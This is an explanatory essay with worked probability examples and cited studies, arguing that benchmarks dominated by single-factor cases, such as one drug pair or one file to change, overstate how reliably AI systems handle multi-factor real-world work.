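# Case Complexity and the Overestimation of AI Capability in Benchmarks

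## What the claim says

Case complexity is the number of things an AI system's answer has to get right in one case, and how those things affect one another. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of test cases for comparing AI systems, consist of cases with only one such thing, such as one diagnosis, one pair of drugs, one contract clause, or one file to change. Cases in ordinary work often contain several. The claim is that a high score on the simple cases can therefore overstate how reliable a system will be in use.

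### One patient on eight drugs

A 74-year-old woman's medication list might contain eight drugs: lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide for blood pressure, ibuprofen for a painful knee, levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, iron tablets, metformin for diabetes, atorvastatin for cholesterol, and lubricating eye drops. Those eight drugs form 28 possible pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and whoever reviews the list has to be right about all of them, including the majority that need no change. Test questions about drug interactions are usually much simpler. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier tests that gave a model two drugs and a yes-or-no question about whether they interact.

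Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI system to check every dose on the list and say what should change. Each drug that the answer must account for is a factor. The eye drops need no check and affect nothing else, so they are a distractor, which is part of the case that does not change the right answer. The factor count, k, is therefore seven. Atorvastatin counts even if no other drug on the list affects it, because the system still has to check its dose. A long list can have a low factor count. Blotske and colleagues also built lists of four to six drugs with exactly one interacting pair in each. The only task was to find that pair, so all the other drugs were distractors.

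Factors interact when the right treatment of one depends on whether another is present. For example, iron reduces the absorption of levothyroxine, so a patient who takes both should take them some hours apart, a precaution that neither drug requires on its own. The interaction order is the number of factors that must be considered together, which is two in this example.

Her ibuprofen, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), forms an interaction of order three with her two blood-pressure drugs, lisinopril (an ACE inhibitor) and hydrochlorothiazide (a diuretic). Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers*, followed 487,372 British users of blood-pressure drugs. They found no overall increase in acute kidney injury when patients combined an NSAID with just one of these drug classes.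 When patients combined an NSAID with a diuretic and either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker, the rate was 31% higher than on the same blood-pressure drugs without the NSAID, and 82% higher in the first 30 days. The pairs may not be entirely harmless, since the first-month estimate for an NSAID plus a diuretic was also raised, though it was too imprecise to be conclusive. Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025), in *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, found about twice the rate of kidney injury on all three drugs as on the two blood-pressure drugs alone. This supports the danger of combining all three, but they did not examine an NSAID with only one of the others.

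A system could therefore judge each pair acceptable and still miss the reason to stop the ibuprofen. Some test sets cannot capture such a case. *MARD* (2026), which presents a model for predicting drug interactions, includes a test set of 5,000 three-drug combinations. The set was built by splitting each combination into pairs and aggregating the results, so its answer key cannot include a danger that arises only when all three drugs are combined.

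The interaction count is the number of separate interactions that the answer must get right. This patient's count is two, assuming for simplicity that nothing else on the list matters; a commercial drug database would probably flag more. The number of drugs does not determine the count. *Potential Drug-Drug Interactions in Hospitalized Medical Patients* reported counts from zero to 30 among 100 hospital patients, who took an average of about seven drugs each.

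The same terms apply to other kinds of work. A contract might cap a supplier's liability in one clause, lift the cap for breaches of confidentiality in another, and define confidential information in a third. A lawyer who wants to know what a client can recover after a leak has to combine all three. In software, a programmer who changes the arguments of a function in one file must also change every file that calls it, and the hundreds of files that never call it are distractors.

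### How an average can mislead

A benchmark score is an average over a chosen set of cases. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and describes a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. One example in the paper is the AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will do with larger numbers.

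Factor count can matter in the same way as the size of the numbers. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write a benchmark score as a weighted mean, in which the success rate on each part of the benchmark counts in proportion to that part's share of the items. They divide benchmarks into clusters of similar questions, but one can equally divide them by factor count:

score = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + …

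Here s₁ is the success rate on cases with one factor and b₁ is the share of the benchmark that such cases make up, and so on for higher counts. The shares together are the case mix. Real work has a case mix of its own, r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the overestimate is the difference between the two averages:

overestimate = (b₁ − r₁)s₁ + (b₂ − r₂)s₂ + (b₃ − r₃)s₃ + …

Some invented numbers show the size that this can reach.

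| Factor count | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 80% | 15% | 40% |
| 6 | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Average success | | 90.5% | 71% |

The system gets half of the six-factor cases wrong and still scores above 90%. Those cases are so rare in the benchmark that getting all of them wrong would lower the score by only another 2.5 points.

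A benchmark overestimates capability in this way only if the system succeeds less often as factors are added and the benchmark has a smaller share of complex cases than real work does. A system that succeeds on 90% of cases, however many factors they involve, will score 90% on any mix of cases. Even if a system's success drops steeply as factors are added, its score will be accurate when the benchmark's mix of cases matches the job's. If the benchmark has a larger share of complex cases than the job, it will underestimate how well such a system would do there.

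The sum assumes that cases with a given factor count are equally hard in the test and in practice, which may be false for reasons unrelated to complexity. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, recount two audits of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, which found that many apparent successes involved leaked solutions or tests too weak to catch a wrong answer. They themselves argue that a benchmark full of compact fixes in one place would under-represent work that needs coordinated changes in several places, and that the overall solve rate would not reveal this skew in the case mix.

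The mix of cases affects some existing benchmarks more than others. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed items from over-represented clusters, accuracy shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, but stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a reading test. Their clusters group questions that a model responds to similarly, so this is evidence about case mix in general, not about complexity.

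In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out a version of this problem in medicine, that a diagnostic test can perform differently in practice if researchers have tried it on too narrow a range of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test, which would look better at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or very probably not, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks. They also describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. A family doctor using figures from hospital patients and unrelated controls would give a positive result a 78% chance of being right, but only 50% using figures from the general population. These examples resemble AI benchmarks in how cases are sampled, but the difficult patients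 in them are borderline cases, which need not have more factors than the others.

### Three versions of the claim

"Complex cases go worse" can mean several things, and the evidence that establishes one of them may do nothing for another.

The weakest version of the claim is that complex cases are harder, for whatever reason. Comparing success rates is enough to support it. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks in simulated workspaces, found that success rates were 23 percentage points lower on tasks that spanned several services than on tasks within one, and they were lower in 28 of 33 test conditions. But tasks that span several services may also be longer or require less familiar actions, so the comparison doesn't show that the number of services caused the gap.

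According to the accumulation version, a system fails more often on complex cases because each added factor is another chance to fail. This lowers joint success, the share of cases in which the system handles every factor and interaction correctly. A system could check each of the woman's drugs as well as it checks a drug on its own and still make at least one mistake on a larger share of long lists than short ones. To test this, researchers need to measure joint success at several factor counts, along with per-factor success, the share of individual factors the system handles correctly. They can then calculate the joint success expected from per-factor success, which is called the product baseline.

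According to the interference version, joint success falls below even that baseline because some factors make the system worse at others. Evidence for this has to include the same system's results on the factors alone and in combination. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) comes close to this design. In one of its experiments, eight models worked on mathematics problems while obeying keyword constraints. They met over 94% of the constraints on average, but their mathematics score dropped to an average of 84%. *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instructions about videos, suggests how such interference can arise. An instruction to adopt a persona can prompt a greeting or a narrative opening, and the extra words can break an exact limit on the form of the answer. The paper treats its analysis of such combinations as diagnostic only, since it did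 not assign constraint types at random and had few examples of some pairs.

Interference is easy to confuse with interaction, which is a property of the case itself. The ibuprofen is a problem because of the other two drugs, whoever reviews the list. Interference depends on the system reviewing the case. If a model makes more mistakes about the metformin dose when seven other drugs are on the list, that is interference, even if metformin interacts with none of them.

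Real results can combine the versions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve simultaneous constraints. Failures were nearly independent, so a model that failed one constraint was not much more or less likely to fail another, and Vasileva concludes that accumulation drives the collapse in joint success. Yet average success on individual constraints also fell, by about 8% of its previous value with each constraint added. This is a load effect, a fall in per-factor success caused by the presence of other factors. Vasileva uses "interference" only for clashes between particular pairs of constraints and finds little of it, but a load effect is interference in the wider sense.

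The weakest version of the claim is enough to establish overestimation, because a score from easy cases overstates performance on hard ones, whatever makes them hard. The cause matters for fixing the problem. If the difficulty comes only from the accumulation of factors, the remedy is to make the system more reliable on each one. If other factors are distracting the system, it may help to split the case and handle the parts separately, though this risks losing the interactions between them.

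### Length, steps and hard subjects

Complex cases tend to be long, and a researcher who varies both together cannot tell which one lowered a model's score. Complexity and length can be varied separately, since eight drug names fit on one line and a sixty-page hospital record may contain only one relevant fact. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of constraints and the length of the conversation independently. Most models' pass rates with three constraints were only about a third of their pass rates with one. Lengthening the conversation from four to ten turns made no detectable difference. In a similar check in the paper on paradoxical interference, longer prompts alone caused only a negligible drop. Neither result rules out an effect of length in much longer inputs.

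Al-Haque and Johnson reached a compatible result from 45,769 software repair tasks. They ranked 54 features of the tasks by how much each helped predict whether a coding agent succeeded. The top three were the number of lines that the correct fix deletes, the number of separate blocks of code it edits, and the distance between those blocks. Prompt length came twentieth, with about a ninth of the weight of the top feature. Only the number of blocks resembles a factor count, and all the attempts came from one model. Features of the code repository, such as its size and directory structure, predicted success almost as well as features of the fix did. This suggests that distractors matter too, since a bigger repository mostly adds files irrelevant to the fix.

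Sequential steps are also different, because each one uses the result of the one before. In a long calculation, an early error carries through to every later step. The pharmacist can check the doses in any order, and an error about the iron tablets doesn't affect the atorvastatin check. Many real tasks involve both kinds of work. A programmer has to find the faulty code before changing it, and may then have to change it in five places.

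Finally, a case with one factor can be very hard. On the lists of four to six drugs, the models that Blotske and colleagues tested did worst on interactions of moderate severity, although every list contained just one interaction. This kind of difficulty makes it hard to compare benchmarks. Leading models score near 100% on IFEval, an older test of instruction following whose items mostly carry one or two constraints, while the best model in *ComplexIF* met every constraint on only 48.4% of the tasks that a program could check. The number of constraints cannot explain the whole difference, because at least one model passed only 16% of the *ComplexIF* tasks that had a single constraint. To control for this, Vasileva drew constraints from the same pool and range of settings at every factor count, then confirmed that the average difficulty of the individual constraints did not vary significantly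 as their number rose.

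## What probability predicts as factors are added

A system that checks a single dose correctly 95% of the time will check a list of eight without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time, even if the length of the list does not affect its accuracy on each dose.

### The product baseline

Let q be the probability that the system handles a factor correctly when the factor stands alone. With two factors, it gets the first right in a share q of cases. It gets the second right in a share q of those, provided that success on one has no bearing on the other. Joint success is then q × q. Every further factor multiplies the result by q again, so the product baseline for k factors is

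joint success = qᵏ

| Factor count | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.95 | 95.0% | 90.3% | 81.5% | 66.3% |
| q = 0.99 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 92.3% |

A benchmark of single-factor cases would put these two systems four points apart. On eight-factor cases they are 26 points apart.

If some factors are harder than others, the baseline is the product of their separate rates, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ. Engineers use the same rule for a series system, a machine that stops when any one component fails. *Degradation Analysis of Probabilistic Parallel Choice Systems* (2014) notes that such a machine is less reliable than its worst component.

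*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula for two problems in one prompt under two conditions. The model must solve each problem as often in the joint prompt as it does alone, and its success on one must be independent of its success on the other. Real cases can break both conditions and can also contain requirements that the formula leaves out.

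### Load, pairs and shared causes

A load effect lowers q itself, so the condition about equal success no longer holds. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of predicting how often six language models from 2024 would follow ten instructions at once. Multiplying the success rates for each instruction given alone missed the observed figure by 34 percentage points on average, while multiplying the rates for each instruction given with the other nine missed by only two. Nearly all the departure from the baseline therefore came from lower success on individual instructions, and hardly any from links between failures.

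A case can also contain requirements that no factor has on its own, such as the need to judge each of the 28 pairs on a list of eight drugs. In general, k factors form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which makes one pair for two factors and six for four. If m of these pairs matter and the system judges each correctly with probability p, joint success becomes

joint success = qᵏ × pᵐ

With q = 0.95, p = 0.99 and all 28 pairs to judge, joint success on eight-factor cases is 50.1%, about 16 points below the product baseline of 66.3%. This shortfall is the interaction penalty. Three-drug dangers, such as the one from ibuprofen and two blood-pressure drugs, could add as many as 56 more requirements.

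A load effect can produce exactly the same numbers. If each added factor multiplies per-factor success by d, a number slightly below one, then per-factor success is q × dᵏ⁻¹ and joint success is qᵏ × dᵏ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. The exponent of d is twice the number of pairs, so joint success falls just as it would if the system also had to judge every pair and got each one right with probability d². In the example, a load effect that lowered per-factor success from 95% on single-factor cases to 91.7% on eight-factor ones would also bring joint success down to 50.1%. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from joint success alone whether a system misses interactions or gets worse at individual factors, and has to score the two separately.

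Shared causes of failure raise joint success for a given per-factor success rate. A system that misreads a whole request may get every factor wrong, but those errors spoil only one case. Suppose a system misunderstands 3% of cases completely and handles 97.9% of the factors correctly in the rest. Its per-factor success is still 95%, but its joint success at eight factors is 82%.

Milder forms of this are common. Although failures in Vasileva's tests were nearly independent overall, a response with the wrong number of sentences broke every constraint that depended on the sentence count. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between AI agents that use computers, found that 12 of 15 models had fewer tasks with one to three failed checks than independent failures would produce, and more tasks with none or at least four.

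With eight factors at 95% each, joint success can be far above the 66.3% baseline but only slightly below it, depending on how much the failures overlap. If no two failures ever fall in the same case, they spoil 8 × 5% = 40% of cases, and joint success is 60%, the lowest possible. If failures always fall together, joint success is 95%, the highest possible. A result well below 60% would mean that per-factor success had dropped or that the system had got interactions between factors wrong.

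### Averages over unequal models and cases

Failures also cluster in pooled results if some models are weaker than others, or some cases harder. Suppose one model handles 99% of factors correctly and another handles 91%. A model at their average of 95% would succeed on 66.3% of eight-factor cases, but these two would succeed on 92.3% and 47.0%, an average of 69.6%.

The gap follows from Jensen's inequality. For any curve that bends upward, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average. The curve qᵏ bends upward for every k above one, so if q varies between models or cases,

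average of qᵏ ≥ (average of q)ᵏ

With two factors, the gap is exactly the variance of q.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, found the same variance term when they studied a method of making software safer in which several teams write the same program independently and the programs vote on each output. Even if the teams never communicate, their programs all tend to fail on the difficult inputs. The probability that two programs fail together equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, so their failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult.

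*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes a later extension in which the teams use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. The same can happen with two kinds of factor in one case. A long contract may define every term, which makes the definitions easy to find, but bury the cap on liability on page 40. If the features that make one factor easy tend to make another hard, the chance of getting both right will be lower than the product of their average success rates.

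Repeated attempts at the same tasks show how large the effect of unequal difficulty can be. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, each model attempted 25 tasks eight times. A model called Sol had a 44.1% chance of succeeding on both of two attempts at a task. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its chance of succeeding on every attempt would have fallen to 19.5% over four attempts and 3.8% over eight. The actual figures were 35.8% and 32.0%. Sol passed eight of the tasks on every attempt and never passed five others.

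This matters when a researcher calculates a baseline from pooled data. At eight constraints, Vasileva's 15 models met 40.7% of individual constraints on average. Raising that rate to the eighth power predicts that they would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time, but they did so 5.7% of the time. Pooling probably accounts for much of the difference, because the models' average success on individual constraints ranged from 15.5% to 79.8% over all the tests. A gap that large could easily hide a real interaction penalty. It is safer to calculate the baseline for each model and each case, using the rates for the factors in that case, and then average the results.

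### The size of the overestimate

If joint success follows the product baseline, the success rates in the formula for the overestimate are powers of q:

overestimate = (b₁ − r₁)q + (b₂ − r₂)q² + (b₃ − r₃)q³ + …

As before, b stands for shares of the benchmark and r for shares of real work. The table shows an example with q = 0.95. The last column adds the requirement that the system also judge every pair correctly, which it does with probability 0.99. The shares are invented, and an evaluator would have to estimate them from records of real work.

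| Factor count | Share of benchmark | Share of real work | Success on factors | Success on factors and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 0% | 20% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Average over benchmark | | | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| Average over real work | | | 83.8% | 78.8% |

The benchmark overstates success by about 10 points if factors don't interfere with each other, and by 15 points if some pairs do. Pair interference lowers the benchmark score by only 0.2 points, because benchmark cases contain an average of 0.2 pairs. Real cases contain an average of 7.7, and success on them drops by five points. A developer who watched only the benchmark would be unlikely to notice that the system gets one pair in a hundred wrong.

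When q is close to one, a case with k factors fails with a probability of about k(1 − q). The overestimate is therefore roughly (1 − q) times the difference in average factor count between the real work and the benchmark. Cases average 3.6 factors in the real work and 1.2 in this benchmark, so for q = 0.99 the approximation gives an overestimate of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 from the full sum.

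Raising q from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore shrinks the overestimate from 10 points to about two. But the benchmark still underestimates the failure rate by at least as large a factor, since the rate in real work is 2.7 times the benchmark's at q = 0.95 and 2.9 times at q = 0.99.

### Composed coding problems

The formulas above don't explain why a load effect should exist. *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues, 2024) derives one from the way language models write. The paper measures difficulty by generation complexity, the average number of attempts a model needs to produce one correct program, which is one divided by its success rate. If a model solves each of two problems one time in ten, both have a complexity of 10. If it writes the two programs separately and a tester can check only the combination, both will be right about once in 100 attempts.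 With k such problems, the model needs an average of 10ᵏ attempts, so attempts grow exponentially even at the product baseline, and the theorem concerns growth beyond that baseline.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and uses these to pick the next token at random. Wolf and colleagues assume that putting a second problem in the same prompt adds random noise to the scores. They also assume that the noise stays within fixed limits and is as likely to favour the correct token as to count against it.

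Such noise still does harm. Say that the correct token has a 50% chance at each of two steps, and that noise of equal size pushes one chance up to 88% and the other down to 12%. The chance of getting both right falls from 25% to 10.5%. Over a long program these losses multiply, and the theorem puts the number of attempts at

N₁₂ ≥ N₁ × N₂ × exp(Δ(L₁ + L₂)/4)

N₁₂ is the complexity of the two problems in one prompt, and N₁ and N₂ are their complexities in separate prompts. L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of their shortest correct solutions in tokens. Δ measures the average loss per token from the noise. The extra growth is exponential in the length of the code, so it depends only indirectly on the number of factors.

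The bound holds with high probability if the solutions are long enough, there are not too many different correct programs, and the model is never almost certain of the next token. Since models are almost certain of many tokens, Wolf and colleagues argue that only the uncertain tokens need to count.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with 200 attempts per problem. For most pairs of short exercises, the joint prompt took about twice as many attempts as the separate prompts, and for some it took ten times as many. For most pairs of harder contest problems, it took at least five times as many, and for some, 20 times as many. They also found that the joint prompt lowered the probability the model gave to known correct solutions by a factor of about 2.7 for every 20 tokens.

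Over 200 tokens, that last rate would imply a 22,000-fold increase in attempts. An experiment with 200 attempts per problem could not have detected so large an increase, but the smaller increases it did find are hard to reconcile with that figure. The theorem is therefore more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. Model size also matters. The larger Llama 3 70B did much better on the same contest pairs, although most combinations of four problems still took over five to ten times as many attempts as solving the problems in separate prompts.

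If each part has its own test, a programmer can keep the first correct solution to each, so the numbers of attempts are added instead of multiplied. The two problems with a complexity of 10 then take about 20 attempts in total when the model works on them separately, instead of 100.

Real checks make mistakes, and Liu and colleagues calculate how much those mistakes matter. In their procedure, a system checks each step, tries again if the check rejects the result, and otherwise continues from the accepted result. More retries make the system less likely to get stuck, but they don't change the share of accepted results that are wrong. To guarantee a 95% chance that all steps succeed in the worst case, that share has to stay below 0.64% for eight steps and below 0.05% for a hundred.

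One of their hypothetical examples has 100 steps, a check that rejects half of all results, and at most 12 attempts per step. If only one in 5,000 accepted results is wrong, the whole task succeeds over 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. If one in 100 accepted results is wrong and the system cannot repair errors later, the success rate cannot exceed 37%, however many retries are allowed.

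*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme use of the same idea. The system splits a task into the smallest possible steps, takes a vote among several attempts at each one, and discards outputs whose form suggests a mistake. An exact tool, such as a calculator, can help even more with the steps it covers. If the system uses the tool correctly, those steps succeed close to 100% of the time and barely lower the product.

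Retrying the whole case is less efficient, because a single attempt has to get everything right. Liu and colleagues gave eight models 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. On one attempt, the models solved both problems in a pair 8.2% of the time on average. With up to 128 attempts, at least one attempt solved both problems for 33.3% of pairs, although the sampling settings also changed with the number of attempts. Someone would still have to identify which attempt was correct.

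Retries also help less when problems differ in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that on any one mathematics problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Average success over a set of problems improves far more slowly, because a few problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. In Vasileva's tests, allowing three models five attempts raised joint success by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas independent retries would have raised it by 51 to 54.

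### When one mistake does not spoil the case

All of this treats a case as a conjunction, where the answer is right only if every part is right. That describes some work poorly.

A grader who gives partial credit for each factor records an average score of q at every factor count. Both case mixes in the worked example would then score 95%, and there would be no overestimate. Some work also tolerates a few errors. A system with q = 0.95 gets at least seven of eight factors right 94.3% of the time. That may be good enough for a summary of eight reports, but not for a change to a function that eight other files call.

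With redundancy, one success out of several is enough. Two reviewers who each miss 5% of errors will together miss only 0.25%, if their misses are independent. Eckhardt and Lee's result gives reason to doubt this independence, and AI models show a similar pattern. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) reports that models failed the same test items together a median of 57% more often than predicted, even though the prediction allowed for some items being harder than others.

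A system can also correct its own errors before it finishes. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that a response of n tokens is right falls as (1 − e)ⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that this holds only if errors are independent, whereas a language model takes its earlier output into account as it writes. The paper also cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a response. A system reviewing a drug list might approve the iron tablets, then reach the levothyroxine and go back to change the timing. Only the final answer counts, so a calculation that treated every error along the way as a failure would underestimate how often the system succeeds.

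Some added factors make a case easier by narrowing the range of possible answers. A fever has many possible causes, but a fever in someone just back from a region with malaria suggests a particular test. One part of an answer can also help with another, which can raise joint success above the product baseline. In *Multi-Task Inference*, Son, Baek and colleagues (2024) expected models to do worse with two or three subtasks in one prompt than with each on its own, but found that they did better. Wolf and colleagues mostly joined unrelated problems, which left little room for this kind of help. The parts of a real program are usually related, so the penalty there could well be smaller than their theorem suggests.

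## How many factors benchmark cases and real cases contain

To tell whether a benchmark has too few complex cases, researchers need to count the factors in both its cases and real ones, but they have rarely counted both in the same way.

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists the average number of constraints per prompt in several tests of instruction following. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) reports a language model's count of the constraints in about 57,600 prompts that programmers had written into software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a test with simulated patients, and Blotske and colleagues both quote figures on real patients from earlier research.

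In software, *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) counted the files that a correct fix changes in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have checked, and in the harder SWE-bench Pro. *PR4Code* (Donato, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) counted changed files in 13,339 pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers propose to a project.

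| What is counted | In tests | In real work | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints per prompt | IFEval: average 1.5 | Prompts in GitHub code: average 2.28; 27.4% have none and nearly 14% have five or more | Qi and colleagues for IFEval; a language model's labels for GitHub, from Basmov and colleagues |
| Constraints per agent instruction | IFEval, as above | Instructions for 50 agents: average 11.9 | Real system prompts that Qi and colleagues chose for their complexity |
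| Conditions per patient | Exam questions: one correct answer | Over half of people aged 65 and over have at least two | A 2012 study that Kesmen and colleagues cite |
| Drugs per patient | Two, three, or four to six | Outpatients: 4–7; inpatients: 7–15 | The test of Blotske and colleagues, and earlier work they cite |
| Files per code change | More than one file in 14% of SWE-bench Verified and 86% of SWE-bench Pro | One or two files in 75% of Java and 70% of Python pull requests | Reference fixes for the tests; GitHub records for real work, including tests and documentation |

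In every row of the table, at least one well-known test looks simpler than real work, but some of the gaps are small or partly due to how people counted. The table leaves out interactions between factors because figures on them are much scarcer.

### Prompts and agents

IFEval's prompts are only slightly simpler than ordinary prompts in software. They average 0.8 fewer constraints than the product baseline. If a system meets each constraint 95% of the time, that difference would make IFEval overstate how often the system meets every constraint in a prompt by at most about four percentage points. SysBench, a test whose system prompts come from real user logs, averages 2.4 constraints, close to the GitHub figure.

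The GitHub average may be somewhat low. Basmov and colleagues checked the language model's labels and found that one recurring error was failing to split a complex block of text into separate instructions. They also searched only Python code that used two popular programming interfaces, and did not aim to cover prompts for agents, which work through a task in many steps.

Agent prompts can be far more demanding than those in tests like IFEval. Qi and colleagues collected the standing instructions of 50 agents, including the coding tool Cursor, and combined each with about 20 user requests. The resulting prompts average 1,723 words. For a prompt with 12 constraints, each met 95% of the time, the product baseline is 54%, compared with about 93% for a test like IFEval.

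That gap is large, but it doesn't describe the average agent, because the instructions were chosen partly for their complexity. The user requests are also less real than the system prompts, since GPT-4o drafted them and people then rewrote them. Some constraints apply only in certain circumstances, such as a rule about Markdown formatting that matters only if the answer uses Markdown. When such a rule doesn't apply, it is a distractor, so a typical case must contain fewer than 11.9 factors.

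Other tests set far more constraints than typical prompts do. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes IFScale, which asks a model to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report. Few programmers write prompts like that, and a low score on IFScale would be weak evidence of how a model handles a prompt with two constraints. The program-checked tasks in *ComplexIF* average only 1.7 constraints, but half of its other tasks have six or more criteria. Xu and colleagues say that real requests often combine several constraints, but they do not count how many.

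### Patients and drug lists

A question with one correct answer can still involve several factors. For example, an exam question might ask which painkiller suits a patient with kidney disease and a stomach ulcer, and the answer has to account for both conditions. DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records, is a clearer example of single-factor cases because each patient has only one condition to diagnose.

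The figure for older people also needs care, because someone with two conditions may not need help with both at once. A man with diabetes and arthritis might see a doctor about an ear infection whose treatment neither condition affects. The share of consultations in which several conditions are relevant could therefore be much lower than the share of patients who have several conditions.

*CLIMB* corrects for the simplicity of earlier tests, but its mix of cases is also artificial. Kesmen and colleagues generated equal numbers of patients with one, two, three and four conditions, so three-quarters of the cases have more than one. Half of the cases come from a decision aid for treating children. The even spread works well for measuring how success changes with the number of conditions. Overall, no model named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews, but because of the even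 spread, this result is not an estimate for any particular clinic.

Benchmark drug lists differ from real ones more in the number of interactions than in the number of drugs. The longest lists that Blotske and colleagues used are about as long as a typical outpatient's, but each has only one interacting pair. Four to seven drugs form between 6 and 21 pairs, and 7 to 15 drugs form between 21 and 105, any number of which might interact. *Potential Drug-Drug Interactions in Hospitalized Medical Patients* reports counts of interacting pairs as high as 30. A test in which every list has exactly one interacting pair cannot show whether a system raises false alarms about a safe list or misses other interactions after finding the first.

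Much real prescribing is uncomplicated, though. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) used the health records of adults in one region of England. In a test set of 200,000 patients, only 8,326, or about 4%, met any of ten indicators of unsafe prescribing. The indicators cover a limited set of known hazards, so other patients may have had problems too.

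The team drew 100 of the 300 patients for its evaluation from that 4%, and matched another 100 to them on age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent medical events. This gave the team enough difficult cases to study but made the sample much more complex than the population. The team calculated a separate estimate for the whole population.

These records also contained far more distractors than a short drug list does. Patients with any recorded events at their family doctor's practice had a median of 666, and a system reviewing a patient's drugs has to identify which of those events matter.

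### Code changes

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) reports that 83% of tasks in the original SWE-bench involve editing one file and 65% involve editing one function. Real pull requests change more files on average, 3.47 in Java projects and 4.26 in Python projects, but a few very large ones raise those averages.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how files are counted. Donato and colleagues counted every changed file, including tests, documentation and settings, whereas SWE-bench keeps the tests separate from the reference fix. More than a third of the pull requests changed at least one test file. Repairing one file and updating its test would therefore count as two changed files in their data but one in SWE-bench.

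The median number of changed files also depends on which pull requests are included. Donato and colleagues kept only those with a reasonably full description and certain keywords, and found a median of two. In a random sample of 300 pull requests without these filters, the median was three. For individual commits, the smaller steps that make up a pull request, the median was two files in Java and one in Python.

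*Skywork-SWE* (2025), a collection of 10,169 tasks in a format similar to SWE-bench's, is perhaps the fairest comparison. The reference fix edits a single file in 41.6% of the tasks and no more than three files in over 80%. This would put real work between SWE-bench Verified, where 86% of fixes change one file, and SWE-bench Pro, where only 14% do. However, tasks must pass validation to be included, so the collection is not a random sample of programmers' work.

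Line counts are less useful because they vary so much between projects. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) cites earlier figures, including medians of 24 changed lines at Google, 20 in GitHub pull requests and 263 at the telecoms company Lucent. The random sample of 300 had a median of 95.5.

A programmer might need to understand many files to change one. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded which files an agent opened while working on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 opened more, but no more than three in 55.7% of the tasks it solved. These figures exclude failed tasks, some of which may have required reading more files. For the solved tasks, they suggest that the rest of the project often had little bearing on the answer.

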